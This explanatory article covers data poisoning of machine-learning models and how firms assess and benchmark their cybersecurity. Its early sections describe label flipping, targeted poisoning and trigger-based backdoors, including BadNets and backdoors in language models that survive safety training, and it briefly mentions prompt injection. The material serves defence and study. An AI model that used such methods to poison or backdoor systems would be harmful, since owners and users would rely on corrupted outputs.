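# Cybersecurity management and data poisoning: how firms can protect the AI systems they use

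## What data poisoning is and how it relates to ordinary security breaches

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that a machine-learning model learns something its owner does not want. It concerns any firm that trains a model, adapts one that another company trained, or buys one ready-made, because a model's behaviour comes largely from its data and only partly from code that a programmer can read. A firm that uses AI therefore has to keep corrupted data out of whatever its models learn from, in addition to the older job of keeping intruders out of its systems. The two jobs overlap, but corrupted data can still reach a model even if the firm is good at keeping intruders out.

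A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a common case in industry, the developer collects examples labeled with the right answer, such as payments marked "fraud" or "legitimate". A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters until the function's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model's rule for recognizing fraud therefore comes from the examples rather than from a programmer, and the algorithm fits false examples the same way it fits true ones.

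Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer trains the model on text from across the internet to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then fits the model to a particular use by training it further on a much smaller dataset, often of good answers written by people. Different organisations often carry out the two stages. A bank that fine-tunes a bought model on its own customer letters inherits whatever the model learned from its pretraining data, and adds the risks of its own letters.

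A security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack. Examples include tested backups and multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. A breach is an incident in which someone gains access to systems or data without permission.

### A fraud model with one learned number

Suppose a bank gives every payment a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and its model learns only the threshold above which it blocks a payment. Training sets that threshold midway between the average scores of past legitimate payments and past frauds. If the 100 legitimate payments average 20 and the frauds average 80, the threshold is (20 + 80) / 2 = 50.

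An attacker now gets 25 extra payments into the training data, each with a score of 100 and labelled legitimate. The average score of the 125 payments labelled legitimate becomes (100 × 20 + 25 × 100) / 125 = 36, so the threshold moves to (36 + 80) / 2 = 58. The bank now lets through any fraud scoring between 50 and 58, which it would have blocked last month.

With *n* genuine payments averaging *m*, and *k* poisoned ones that all score *s*, the threshold moves by ½ × *k*/(*n* + *k*) × (*s* − *m*). In this example, that is ½ × 0.2 × 80 = 8. The damage therefore depends on the poisoned share of the data and on how far the poisoned samples lie from the genuine ones. Twenty-five payments labelled legitimate at the very top of the scale would look odd to anyone who plotted the scores. An attacker who used a less conspicuous score of 60 would need 67 payments for the same effect. The bank might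 mistake the change for an improvement, because honest customers whose payments score between 50 and 58 would stop complaining about blocked transfers.

Attackers can seldom write the labels in a real bank's training data, but *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) describes how they might poison the data without doing so. The simulated attacker submits fraudulent transfers that resemble the victim's normal spending. When the detector misses one, the bank records it as legitimate and includes it in the next round of training. This shifts the detector's boundary between legitimate and fraudulent transfers, and lets a slightly larger theft through. The researchers tested the attack on two sets of real bank transactions with synthetic frauds added. When the attacker had limited or no knowledge of the detector, the bank caught the attack between 55% and 91% of the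 time. Even so, the attacks lasted up to a couple of months, and the average theft was between €41,995 and €388,342, depending on the set-up. An attacker with full knowledge of the system went unnoticed and took up to a million euros from thirty victims, though few real thieves would know that much.

### Degraded models, chosen targets and backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall, until its owner can no longer rely on it. The crudest method is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to training examples and may need a large share of the data to work. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only on a small number of inputs the attacker has picked, so that one supplier's invoices always pass, for example. Backdoor poisoning plants hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger,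 such as a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. Backdoor poisoning requires more of the attacker, who has to get the trigger into the training data and then into the input when the model is used.

For a defender, the main practical difference between label flipping and backdoors is what shows up in routine testing. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two attacks on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images from each set, with 5%, 10% or 20% of them poisoned, and tested on 2,000 clean images. For the backdoor, they put a small white square in the corner of the poisoned images and labelled them all as one class. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does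 what the attacker wanted. The results for the digits at 20% poisoning were as follows.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, labels flipped | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 89.80% | 98.84% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 79.05% | 82.85% | 99.56% |
| Random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.25% | 100% |

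Flipped labels lowered the two linear models' accuracy by five to seven points, which a firm that tracks accuracy would probably notice. The backdoored models appear normal, yet the backdoor's success rate never fell below 96.67% in any test. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was largely unaffected by flipped labels, but the backdoor worked most reliably on it, so resistance to one kind of poisoning does not imply resistance to another. These are toy models with a visible trigger, and even the lowest dose was one training image in twenty. The experiment demonstrates the contrast well, but it would be a mistake to apply its percentages to a commercial system.

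The damage from flipped labels varies a great deal between experiments. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of the labels in a set of insurance claims and report that accuracy in fraud detection fell by up to 22%. They used a random forest, as did Khan and Abusager, whose model lost less than one point with the same share of labels flipped. Fraud data may be harder to classify. But Kure and colleagues describe poisoning the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so wrong labels in the test set may account for part of the loss, which makes their figure weak evidence of the size of the effect.

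Targeted poisoning can have little effect on a model's overall accuracy when the attacked class is a small share of the test data. If that share is 3% and the attack doesn't affect other classes, overall accuracy can fall by at most three points, even if the model gets every member of the class wrong. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, sets out this limit and tests it on a model that identifies vehicles from street recordings in Melbourne. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars made the model classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

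The limit is sound and matters a good deal for fraud detection, where the class worth attacking is nearly always rare. The experiment is less convincing. Cars make up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would have scored almost as well as the unpoisoned model. If that model had recognised trucks properly, missing nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered accuracy by about two and a half points, but Dahme found no loss. The clean model may have been poor at recognising trucks from the start. The training data contained only about 182 trucks, so 48 false labels corrupted roughly a quarter of the class.

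### Misleading a model after training

Data poisoning happens before or during training. Other attacks target the finished model through its inputs and leave the training data unchanged. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who put black and white stickers on road signs to defeat a sign classifier. They also report more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face-recognition service, in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing images of somebody else. Prompt injection is a similar attack on language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same text channel, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page or document that the system will later process. Planting documents in a retrieval store, the collection a deployed system searches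 before it answers, also belongs in this category because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

In the fraud example, evasion means shaping a theft so that it scores 49. The threshold remains at 50, so the next thief has to do the same work. Poisoning moves the threshold for everyone until the bank retrains on clean data. An investigator should therefore look for evasion in the logs of recent inputs and for poisoning in the history of the training data.

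A firm that keeps retraining on the data its system processes cannot separate the two so neatly, because the theft that scored 49 becomes a "legitimate" training example next month. Paladini and colleagues simulated an attack on bank fraud detectors that works this way. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as a defining weakness of the field in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI. Financial models often trigger further automatic steps, such as blocking a payment or approving a loan, with little human review. The results then become inputs to later decisions, so a small distortion can persist and grow.

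### From worm signatures to neural networks

Poisoning began as a problem for security software. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The system looked for features common to all samples of a worm's traffic. Researchers fed it suspicious-looking traffic with fake common features, and it produced misleading signatures. In 2008 another group attacked spam filters with spam messages that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. Filters trained on those messages associated the ordinary words with spam and blocked legitimate email. Both groups tried to make the tool useless, and both assumed an attacker who knew the training data and the algorithm.

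Backdoors arrived in 2017 with BadNets, in which researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting neural network assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. Later variants worked without false labels, or used physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. With language models, concern has shifted towards shared components. Backdoors in a pretrained model can survive a customer's fine-tuning and even additional safety training, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a joint experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

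Few cases of poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training, and the incidents they list all involve systems that kept learning from the public. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it in less than a day, after users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Someone also submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, which led to the family being misclassified. The list cannot include attacks that nobody noticed, and backdoors are designed to be hard to notice.

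### Poisoning with and without a breach

In all three incidents, the attackers used the systems as any member of the public could, and the owners collected the poisoned data themselves. Password policies and network defences do not prevent such attacks, because they require no break-in.

An outsider needs a breach to alter data that a firm keeps to itself, so preventing poisoning overlaps here with ordinary security. Dahme assumes an attacker who can write to some stage of the training pipeline, such as the file that records which label belongs to which recording. The attacker could be a malicious employee, or an intruder at the outside company that does the labelling, in which case the firm's own defences may never be tested. Companies tend to think of a breach as theft and ask afterwards which records the intruder copied, but an intruder can poison data without copying anything. Changing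 48 entries in a label file takes moments, and the effect appears only after the next training run, perhaps long after the firm has closed the incident. After any breach that reached training data, the firm therefore also has to ask what the intruder could have changed.

Public data is outside the firm's defences. Publishers of large training sets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content before developers download it. This attack does not require breaking into any system.

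Some people poison public data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to fill the web with misleading material so that future models will learn from it, and artists who use a tool called Nightshade to alter their pictures so that they mislead AI systems trained on them. According to the article, commercial chatbots are hard to poison this way because their makers filter the data they collect. The danger is greater, it argues, for the narrower systems of hospitals and banks, which use less data and often undergo fewer checks. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

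States may also be trying to poison AI models. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that reportedly tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda. Follow-up work by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. But a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on, so the citations are better evidence that the material reaches users than that it has poisoned any model.

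### What managers said in 2021

*Cybersecurity Management of AI Systems* (Shukla, Parada and Pearlson, 2021), from the MIT Sloan School of Management, is an early account of how these issues look from inside companies. Over four months, the researchers held 20 interviews in 15 organisations, each lasting at least half an hour. They spoke to nine managers, four developers, four security specialists, two academics and a regulator. The organisations included technology companies, financial firms, retailers and a healthcare start-up, chosen because AI played an important part in their products, internal processes or regulatory work. The researchers then tagged each remark in the transcripts by subject and grouped the tags into seven themes.

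One difficulty the interviewees raised was telling a valid output from a tampered one. Firms buy these systems to find patterns that people miss, so a surprising answer may be a real pattern, the result of an attack, or an ordinary bug. With conventional software, a tester knows the right output in advance and can compare. The later backdoor experiments suggest that the interviewees were right to worry and that the problem is worse than they described, since a poisoned model may give no surprising answers until someone supplies the trigger.

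Interviewees also worried about third-party components. Developers seldom build a model from scratch. They download pretrained models, code libraries and datasets, and often cannot tell how the suppliers made them. One interviewee asked how anyone could know that a downloaded model had not been manipulated. Shukla and colleagues advise vetting suppliers more closely, and warn that a library is not necessarily safe now just because it is popular or was approved before an update.

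Data also arrived too fast and in too large a volume for anyone to check each item, and the researchers doubted that managers would recognise a malicious item even if they saw it. They mention a skin-cancer detector that learned to classify any picture with a ruler in it as melanoma, because most of the training pictures of malignant lesions happened to include one. Nobody had attacked that system, but the pattern went unnoticed even though it was far easier to see than one a careful attacker would leave. The researchers recommend monitoring the data continuously for unexpected shifts, which they describe as a starting point and not a complete solution.

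Twenty interviews can show that a difficulty exists and how people who face it describe it. They are also reasonably good at revealing common problems. If one manager in ten had a given problem, interviews with twenty randomly chosen managers would turn it up at least once about 88% of the time. But they are poor at measuring how common a problem is. If ten of the twenty reported it, the true share could still plausibly be anywhere between about 27% and 73%. This sample was not random, fewer than half of the interviewees were managers, and the study doesn't report how many people raised each theme. The researchers had also concluded in an earlier phase of the project that compromised outputs are hard to recognise, and their opening question asked people what vulnerabilities they saw, so agreement on that point is less independent than it looks.

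The interviews are also five years old, so they predate the wide business use of chatbots, and firms' practices may have changed since. They are most useful as a record of what firms did not yet have. One interviewee answered "I think nobody has asked me that yet" when asked whether the organisation had any metrics for the security of its AI systems.

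## Assessing a firm's security practices

A firm without metrics for the security of its AI can use the same method that firms already use to assess their other systems. It compares what it does to protect itself with a published list of recommended practices, called a framework. The firm lists its systems and data, chooses a framework, scores each security control, checks the scores against evidence, and ranks the gaps.

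Mistakes in the first list are the hardest to notice later. A system that nobody listed is never scored or ranked, and the finished assessment looks complete without it. The firm can find some of the missing items by checking cloud bills and supplier contracts. It also has to decide which items matter most. In *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, a University of Oxford study, security and insurance professionals said in interviews and focus groups that organisations judge this by an asset's importance to key business processes, by legal requirements, and by the harm that would follow if someone compromised it. Managers can easily underrate training data on all three counts if they think of it as material left over from building the model.

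### Choosing a framework

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF 2.0) is a voluntary list of security outcomes, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. One outcome might be that only authorised people can reach a system, and the firm decides how to achieve it. The firm writes one profile of its current security and another of the security it wants, then compares them to find gaps. The framework is useful for planning and for explaining security to directors, but less useful to an administrator who wants to know which setting to change.

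The CIS Controls, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, are closer to a work list. Version 8.1 has 18 controls divided into 153 safeguards, 56 of which form a starter set for firms with little security staff. Even this list may need trimming. Researchers at Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research built an assessment programme for local governments in the state. Their paper, *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, calls the CIS Controls well prioritised but says the researchers could not reasonably have applied any ready-made standard in full.

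ISO 27001 is an international standard for the system a firm uses to manage its security controls. It covers who is responsible, how the firm assesses its risks, and how it reviews its own work. Independent auditors can certify a firm against it, so it suits suppliers whose customers want proof. However, the firm chooses which parts of the business the certificate covers, and these may include the head office but not the subsidiary that labels the training data. Customers should therefore check the scope of a certificate before relying on it.

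Many firms will want more than one of these. A bank could plan with CSF 2.0, give its administrators the CIS list, and ask its labelling company for an ISO 27001 certificate.

### Checking a score against evidence

A maturity score measures how fully a firm has put a control into practice. Scales vary, but on a simple one, 0 means the control is absent, 1 means it is in place on some systems, 2 on most, 3 on all, and 4 on all and regularly tested.

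Suppose a bank gives itself a 4 for multi-factor login because its policy requires a second factor from every administrator. A tester exports the list of administrator accounts from each system, including the database that holds the fraud labels. The lists contain 50 accounts, and only 41 require a second factor. Of the other nine, four belong to automated programs, two are for emergencies, one belongs to somebody who left in the spring, and two belong to contractors at the labelling company. Coverage is 82%, so the score drops to 2.

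The contractors' accounts are the most worrying because they can change training labels. A tester who checked ten of the 50 accounts at random would have had a 64% chance of missing both (40/50 × 39/49). Administrator lists are usually short enough to check in full instead of sampling. The tester should also search the login records for administrators who logged in with only a password, since older login methods sometimes bypass the requirement for a second factor.

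Averages hide this sort of finding. If the bank has 20 controls with a mean score of 3.0, the correction lowers the mean to 2.9. Directors who see only the mean will not learn that an outsider with one stolen password could relabel frauds as legitimate payments.

AI tools can speed up the paperwork. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes a NIST draft from August 2026 with sample prompts for comparing a firm's policies and interview notes with CSF 2.0 outcomes. One prompt sorts the outcomes into aligned, partially aligned, misaligned and not addressed. NIST stresses that its examples are not an assurance method and that qualified staff should review the output. In the bank's case, an AI system that read only the policy would have reported it as aligned, because it would have needed the account lists to find the problem.

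### Ranking the gaps

Firms usually record their security gaps in a risk register, a table that gives each risk a likelihood, a cost and an owner. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends adding the registers for individual systems to the risk profile of the whole enterprise, so that senior managers weigh technology risks along with the others. The rough calculation below uses invented figures for the bank.

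| Gap | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Share of risk the fix removes | Yearly saving | Yearly cost of fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accounts without a second factor | 2% | €3,000,000 | 80% | €48,000 | €2,000 |
| Web server on unsupported software | 10% | €400,000 | 90% | €36,000 | €30,000 |
| No record of changes to customer data | 5% | €500,000 | 40% | €10,000 | €25,000 |

The saving is the product of the three columns before it. Nobody knows these chances precisely, so the bank should check how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If the chance of someone misusing a label account were only 0.5%, the fix would still save €12,000 a year for €2,000. But replacing the web server would no longer pay for itself if the chance for it were 8% instead of 10%. The bank should therefore fix the label accounts now and look more closely at the web server before deciding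 whether to replace it.

### Which controls reduce breaches and losses

The column for how much risk a fix removes should be based on evidence, but the evidence is patchy. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a meta-review, covers 18 studies of real organisations, eleven from industry and seven from universities. It lists 128 variables and estimates of how each relates to an outcome such as an insurance claim, an infected device or a hijacked account. The studies defined and measured controls too differently for the reviewers to pool the numbers, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

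The reviewers ranked managing the attack surface first and installing security updates quickly second. The attack surface is everything an intruder could reach and try to exploit. Firms reduce it by "hardening" systems, which includes closing unneeded network ports and switching off unused services.

The insurance broker Marsh produced the clearest ranking of security practices by matching firms' questionnaire answers with their later claims. The figures below are some of the reductions in claims that the reviewers took from Marsh's study. A ratio of 5.58 means that if 10% of firms without hardening made a claim, about 1.8% of firms with it did.

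| Control | Reduction in claims (ratio) |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

Other insurers' data also link poor software maintenance to claims. Policyholders of the insurer Coalition were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim if they ran software its maker no longer supported, and 33% more likely if they had left one critical vulnerability unfixed. Updating everything at once would still waste effort, because attackers exploit only about 5% of known vulnerabilities. A firm can start by fixing those listed in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

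Relative figures can make a small difference in risk look large. At-Bay, another insurer, found a claims frequency of 0.19% among firms that ran Microsoft's email server themselves and 0.07% among those on Google's cloud service. The firms running their own server claimed nearly three times as often, but the difference is 12 claims per 10,000 firms.

Multi-factor login has the most puzzling record. Microsoft found that it cut the risk of compromise for an individual account by 99%. A similar study of Google accounts found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password) and 76% of attacks aimed at particular people. Yet it came last among the eleven controls that Marsh tested across whole firms. The reviewers suggest that firms roll it out inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. The bank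 in the example shows how inconsistent rollout could explain the result. Forty-one of its accounts are well protected, but an intruder can still get in through one of the other nine, and the bank would answer yes on a questionnaire that covers only whether it uses multi-factor login.

For this reason, an assessor should measure how well a control works, using figures such as the share of accounts it covers or the median number of days to install an urgent update. The reviewers similarly conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

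### Why these comparisons can mislead

None of the 18 studies in the review was a randomised trial. Most compared firms that had a security control with firms that lacked it, but these firms also differ in other ways. According to the review, financial firms suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls, because criminals target them more. Firms also tend to buy more security just after an attack, which makes the security look like a cause of attacks.

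If the firms most at risk are also the most likely to buy a security control, an effective control can appear to increase breaches. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 firms are attractive targets with a 20% yearly chance of a breach, and the other 800 have a 2% chance. A new control halves the risk for any firm that buys it. It is bought by 160 of the targets, many of them after an earlier attack, and by 160 of the other firms. The buyers can expect 16 + 1.6 = 17.6 breaches a year, a rate of 5.5%. The 680 firms without the control can expect 8 + 12.8 = 20.8, a rate of 3.1%. A naive comparison of these rates would suggest that the control nearly doubles the risk.

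Unreported and unnoticed incidents also distort recorded breach rates. If a monitoring system cuts a firm's true breach rate from 10% to 5% but raises the share of breaches the firm notices from 40% to 80%, the recorded rate stays at 4%. Insurance claims are less distorted than voluntary reports, but a firm cannot claim for a breach it never discovers.

Bias can also make a control look more effective than it is. In a study of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, 69% of firms with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of firms without it. A second login factor does nothing to restore locked files, so the difference is more likely because firms with multi-factor login are better run in general. The same effect may explain part of the high ratio for hardening, since Marsh tested each control separately without adjusting for the others.

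*The Cyber Risk of Non-Financial Firms* (Columba, Cugliari and colleagues, 2026) found related problems in newer data. The researchers at the Bank of Italy used language models to extract signs of cyber risk from Italian firms' financial statements, websites and press coverage. Recorded incidents in their sample rose from 14 in 2019 to 232 in 2023. Firms tended to disclose more about cyber risk only after an attack, so a study that relied on disclosures could mistake recent victims for the most careful firms. The paper also found that an attack worsens a firm's risk index by more than its defences improve it at first, because defences take time to work. But this is partly because the index counts attacks.

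Another worry is that Microsoft and Google had a commercial interest in their results, since they were measuring their own products. It is somewhat reassuring that the top two controls in the review are routine maintenance that an IT team can do with free public guidance. It is also clear how they work. For example, an intruder cannot exploit a service that the firm has switched off. A manager can reasonably put hardening and updates first on this evidence, but it would be a mistake to enter 5.58 in a risk register as the effect of hardening.

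### Ratings made from outside

Customers and insurers often want to judge the security of a firm that will not open its systems to them. Rating companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard scan the parts of the firm's network that face the internet, look for faults such as outdated software, and combine them into a score. A scan is faster than a questionnaire and does not rely on what the firm chooses to report. However, it cannot check internal practices, such as who approves changes to a database.

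These scores predict security incidents to some degree. In the studies that *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* covers, BitSight's overall score predicted incidents better than any single measurement, although BitSight was testing its own product. The score is less useful for deciding what to fix, because it combines many faults without isolating each one's effect. Among companies that host websites, size, measured by the number of addresses and domains a company managed, explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

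Scans work badly for many small and medium-sized firms because the rater's information about which internet addresses belong to them is missing or wrong. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, avoided this problem by visiting firms' websites and recording which technologies they use. They trained a model on these records to estimate the likelihood of a data breach, and describe it as highly accurate. They also found that ransomware victims differ from the wider population of breached firms, so a score built to predict one kind of incident may misjudge the risk of another.

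Rating firms' security by the technology on their websites could extend ratings to millions of firms that now have none. It seems better suited to an insurer setting prices than to a firm repairing its defences, because a website's technology may partly reflect the firm's size, its industry or the age of its equipment. Changing the website would alter the score but might not make the firm safer.

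Even a good score is weak evidence about a single firm, because breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 small firms have a breach in a given year, and a model flags 80% of those firms and 10% of the rest. It flags 160 firms that will have a breach and 980 that will not, so about 14% of the flagged firms will have one. An insurer can use that information, but a customer who drops a supplier because of the flag alone will usually be dropping one that would not have had a breach that year.

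### What to add for AI

Most of the conventional assessment carries over, but it needs new rows. A firm could begin with these.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Which models does the firm use, and what did each learn from? | An inventory checked against cloud bills and supplier contracts |
| Who can change training data or labels? | Account lists and change logs exported from the storage system |
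| Who decides that new data may enter training? | The approval records for the last retraining |
| Could the firm go back to an earlier model? | A trial restoration, with the time it took |

An outside scan reveals almost nothing about any of these practices. The firm also can't use the effect sizes from the meta-review, because its studies measured outcomes such as hijacked accounts and insurance claims, not poisoned models. Requiring multi-factor login for the label database should make poisoning harder, but no one has measured by how much.

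*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's preliminary draft adapting CSF 2.0 to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile adds AI considerations and proposed priorities to each of the framework's detailed outcomes. It is written for firms that already have a security programme, so it supplements the ordinary assessment. The profile is not binding, but Mondaq's article predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a measure of reasonable security.

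The profile is unfinished. Comments closed on January 30, 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller draft during the year. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments. The new name follows an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. Someone searching NIST's website for guidance now has to try both terms.

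Europe has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI. It contains 13 principles across five phases, from design to the disposal of data and models. Several directly concern poisoning, including those on protecting assets, securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, and monitoring behaviour. The UK government had published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI built on that code and on earlier guidelines from British and American security agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, and national standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt or endorse it. A companion document explains how to check a system against the provisions, which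 makes the standard easier to use for scoring than NIST's draft.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will legally require some firms to defend against poisoning. Article 15 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that manipulate a model's training data or pretrained components. Systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article sets no numerical threshold, and the appropriate measures depend on the circumstances and the risks.

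These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A bank's credit-scoring model will therefore normally fall under Article 15. Its fraud detector probably will not, even though fraudsters have an obvious motive to poison it, because Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes fraud detection.

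High-risk systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The provision does not define a significant change, so a lender that retrains its credit model every month will have to decide, probably with a lawyer, whether new training data alone could count as one.

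## Comparing security with peers without revealing secrets

To rank its security gaps, a firm needs to know the yearly chance of an incident and its likely cost, but it can rarely estimate either from its own history. If a bank has had one serious incident in ten years, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from one every 400 years to one every two years. If 20 similar banks pooled ten years of records and counted 20 incidents, the interval would narrow to between one every 16 years and one every six and a half years. Each bank could also use the pooled records to compare its security with that of its peer group.

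Firms seldom share such records. They fear that reporting an attack will hurt their public image, and those that do report one leave out details that competitors could learn from, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Insurers see claims, but *Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, 2024) points out that they lack data on firms' full losses, as opposed to the insured part. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that nobody has an accurate public count of breaches even for last year, because organisations define "breach" differently and miss or conceal many incidents. Data are scarcest for rare, expensive events, according to a review cited in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025).

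The traditional way for firms to compare their security is to have a trusted outsider collect everyone's figures and publish averages. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to take part because an intruder could steal the collected figures or the outsider could leak them by accident.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

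Firms can compute a total without revealing their individual figures. Suppose firms A, B and C lost $40,000, nothing and $110,000. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one firm adds to its figure and the other subtracts. In thousands of dollars, A and B pick 700, A and C pick 250, and B and C pick 900. A submits 40 + 700 + 250 = 990, B submits 0 − 700 + 900 = 200, and C submits 110 − 250 − 900 = −1,040. No submission on its own reveals a firm's loss, but together they add up to 150, the true total, because the random numbers cancel out.

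SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), the MIT platform that de Castro, Lo and colleagues introduced in *SCRAM* (2020), gets the same result with encryption. Every firm fills in an identical spreadsheet and encrypts it before sending it to a central server. The server adds up the entries for each cell without decrypting them, using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. No one can read the total until every participant applies its own secret key. This protects the members well, but one firm that loses interest halfway through can hold up the results for the rest.

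Dividing a sum by the number of firms or incidents gives an average. To learn how losses are spread, the organisers ask each member to enter a 1 beside the range its loss falls in. The sum for each range is then the number of members in it.

The drawback is that researchers can't clean the data. If a firm types $750,000 when it means $75,000, the researchers never see the entry, so they can't question it. A member that deliberately understated its losses would be equally hard to catch.

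### The first trial

The firms in the 2020 trial were large, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. MIT News and Help Net Security both reported seven firms, although Reynolds and colleagues later wrote of six. The firms entered about two years of losses, covering 50 incidents, and said which of nearly 200 recommended security measures had failed in each case.

Three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failure to stop malicious software, communication over unauthorised network ports (numbered channels that a firm should close if it doesn't need them), and poor management of logs of system activity. Every firm had said that it blocked unauthorised ports, so their maturity scores for that control would have looked good despite the group's losses.

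The trial showed that rival companies would take part and that the calculation worked. It included too few firms to estimate how much the failure of a particular defence costs. Reynolds thought that would take 70 or 80 companies. Many other firms were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing.

### Pricing the gap between a firm and its peers

Reynolds and colleagues later used SCRAM to build a model that converts a firm's distance from its peers into a dollar amount. They collected data from 25 large US firms with combined revenue of $23 billion, all members of the same industry group for sharing threat information. Each firm rated itself on 22 security controls, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented", and reported every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000.

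There were four such incidents, with total losses of $580,000. The model starts from two averages:

*P* = 4 / (25 × 2.5) = 0.064 incidents per firm per year

*L* = $580,000 / 4 = $145,000 per incident

An average firm's expected loss is *P* × *L* = $9,280 a year. For any other firm, the model multiplies this by *G*, the Defense Gap Index, which is 1 for a firm with average security and rises as security gets worse.

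To calculate *G*, the researchers first gave each control a weight. Members had named up to five failed controls for each incident, and the researchers divided the loss equally among them. The five controls that were assigned losses share 75% of the weight in proportion to those losses, and the other 17 split the remaining 25% evenly. The weight for testing backups, for example, is 0.75 × 75,000/580,000 = 9.7%.

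| Control | Losses blamed on it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating employee skills | $325,000 | 42.0% |
| Regular training | $90,000 | 11.6% |
| Testing backups | $75,000 | 9.7% |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 | 9.7% |
| Multi-factor login | $15,000 | 1.9% |
| Each of the other 17 | $0 | 1.5% |
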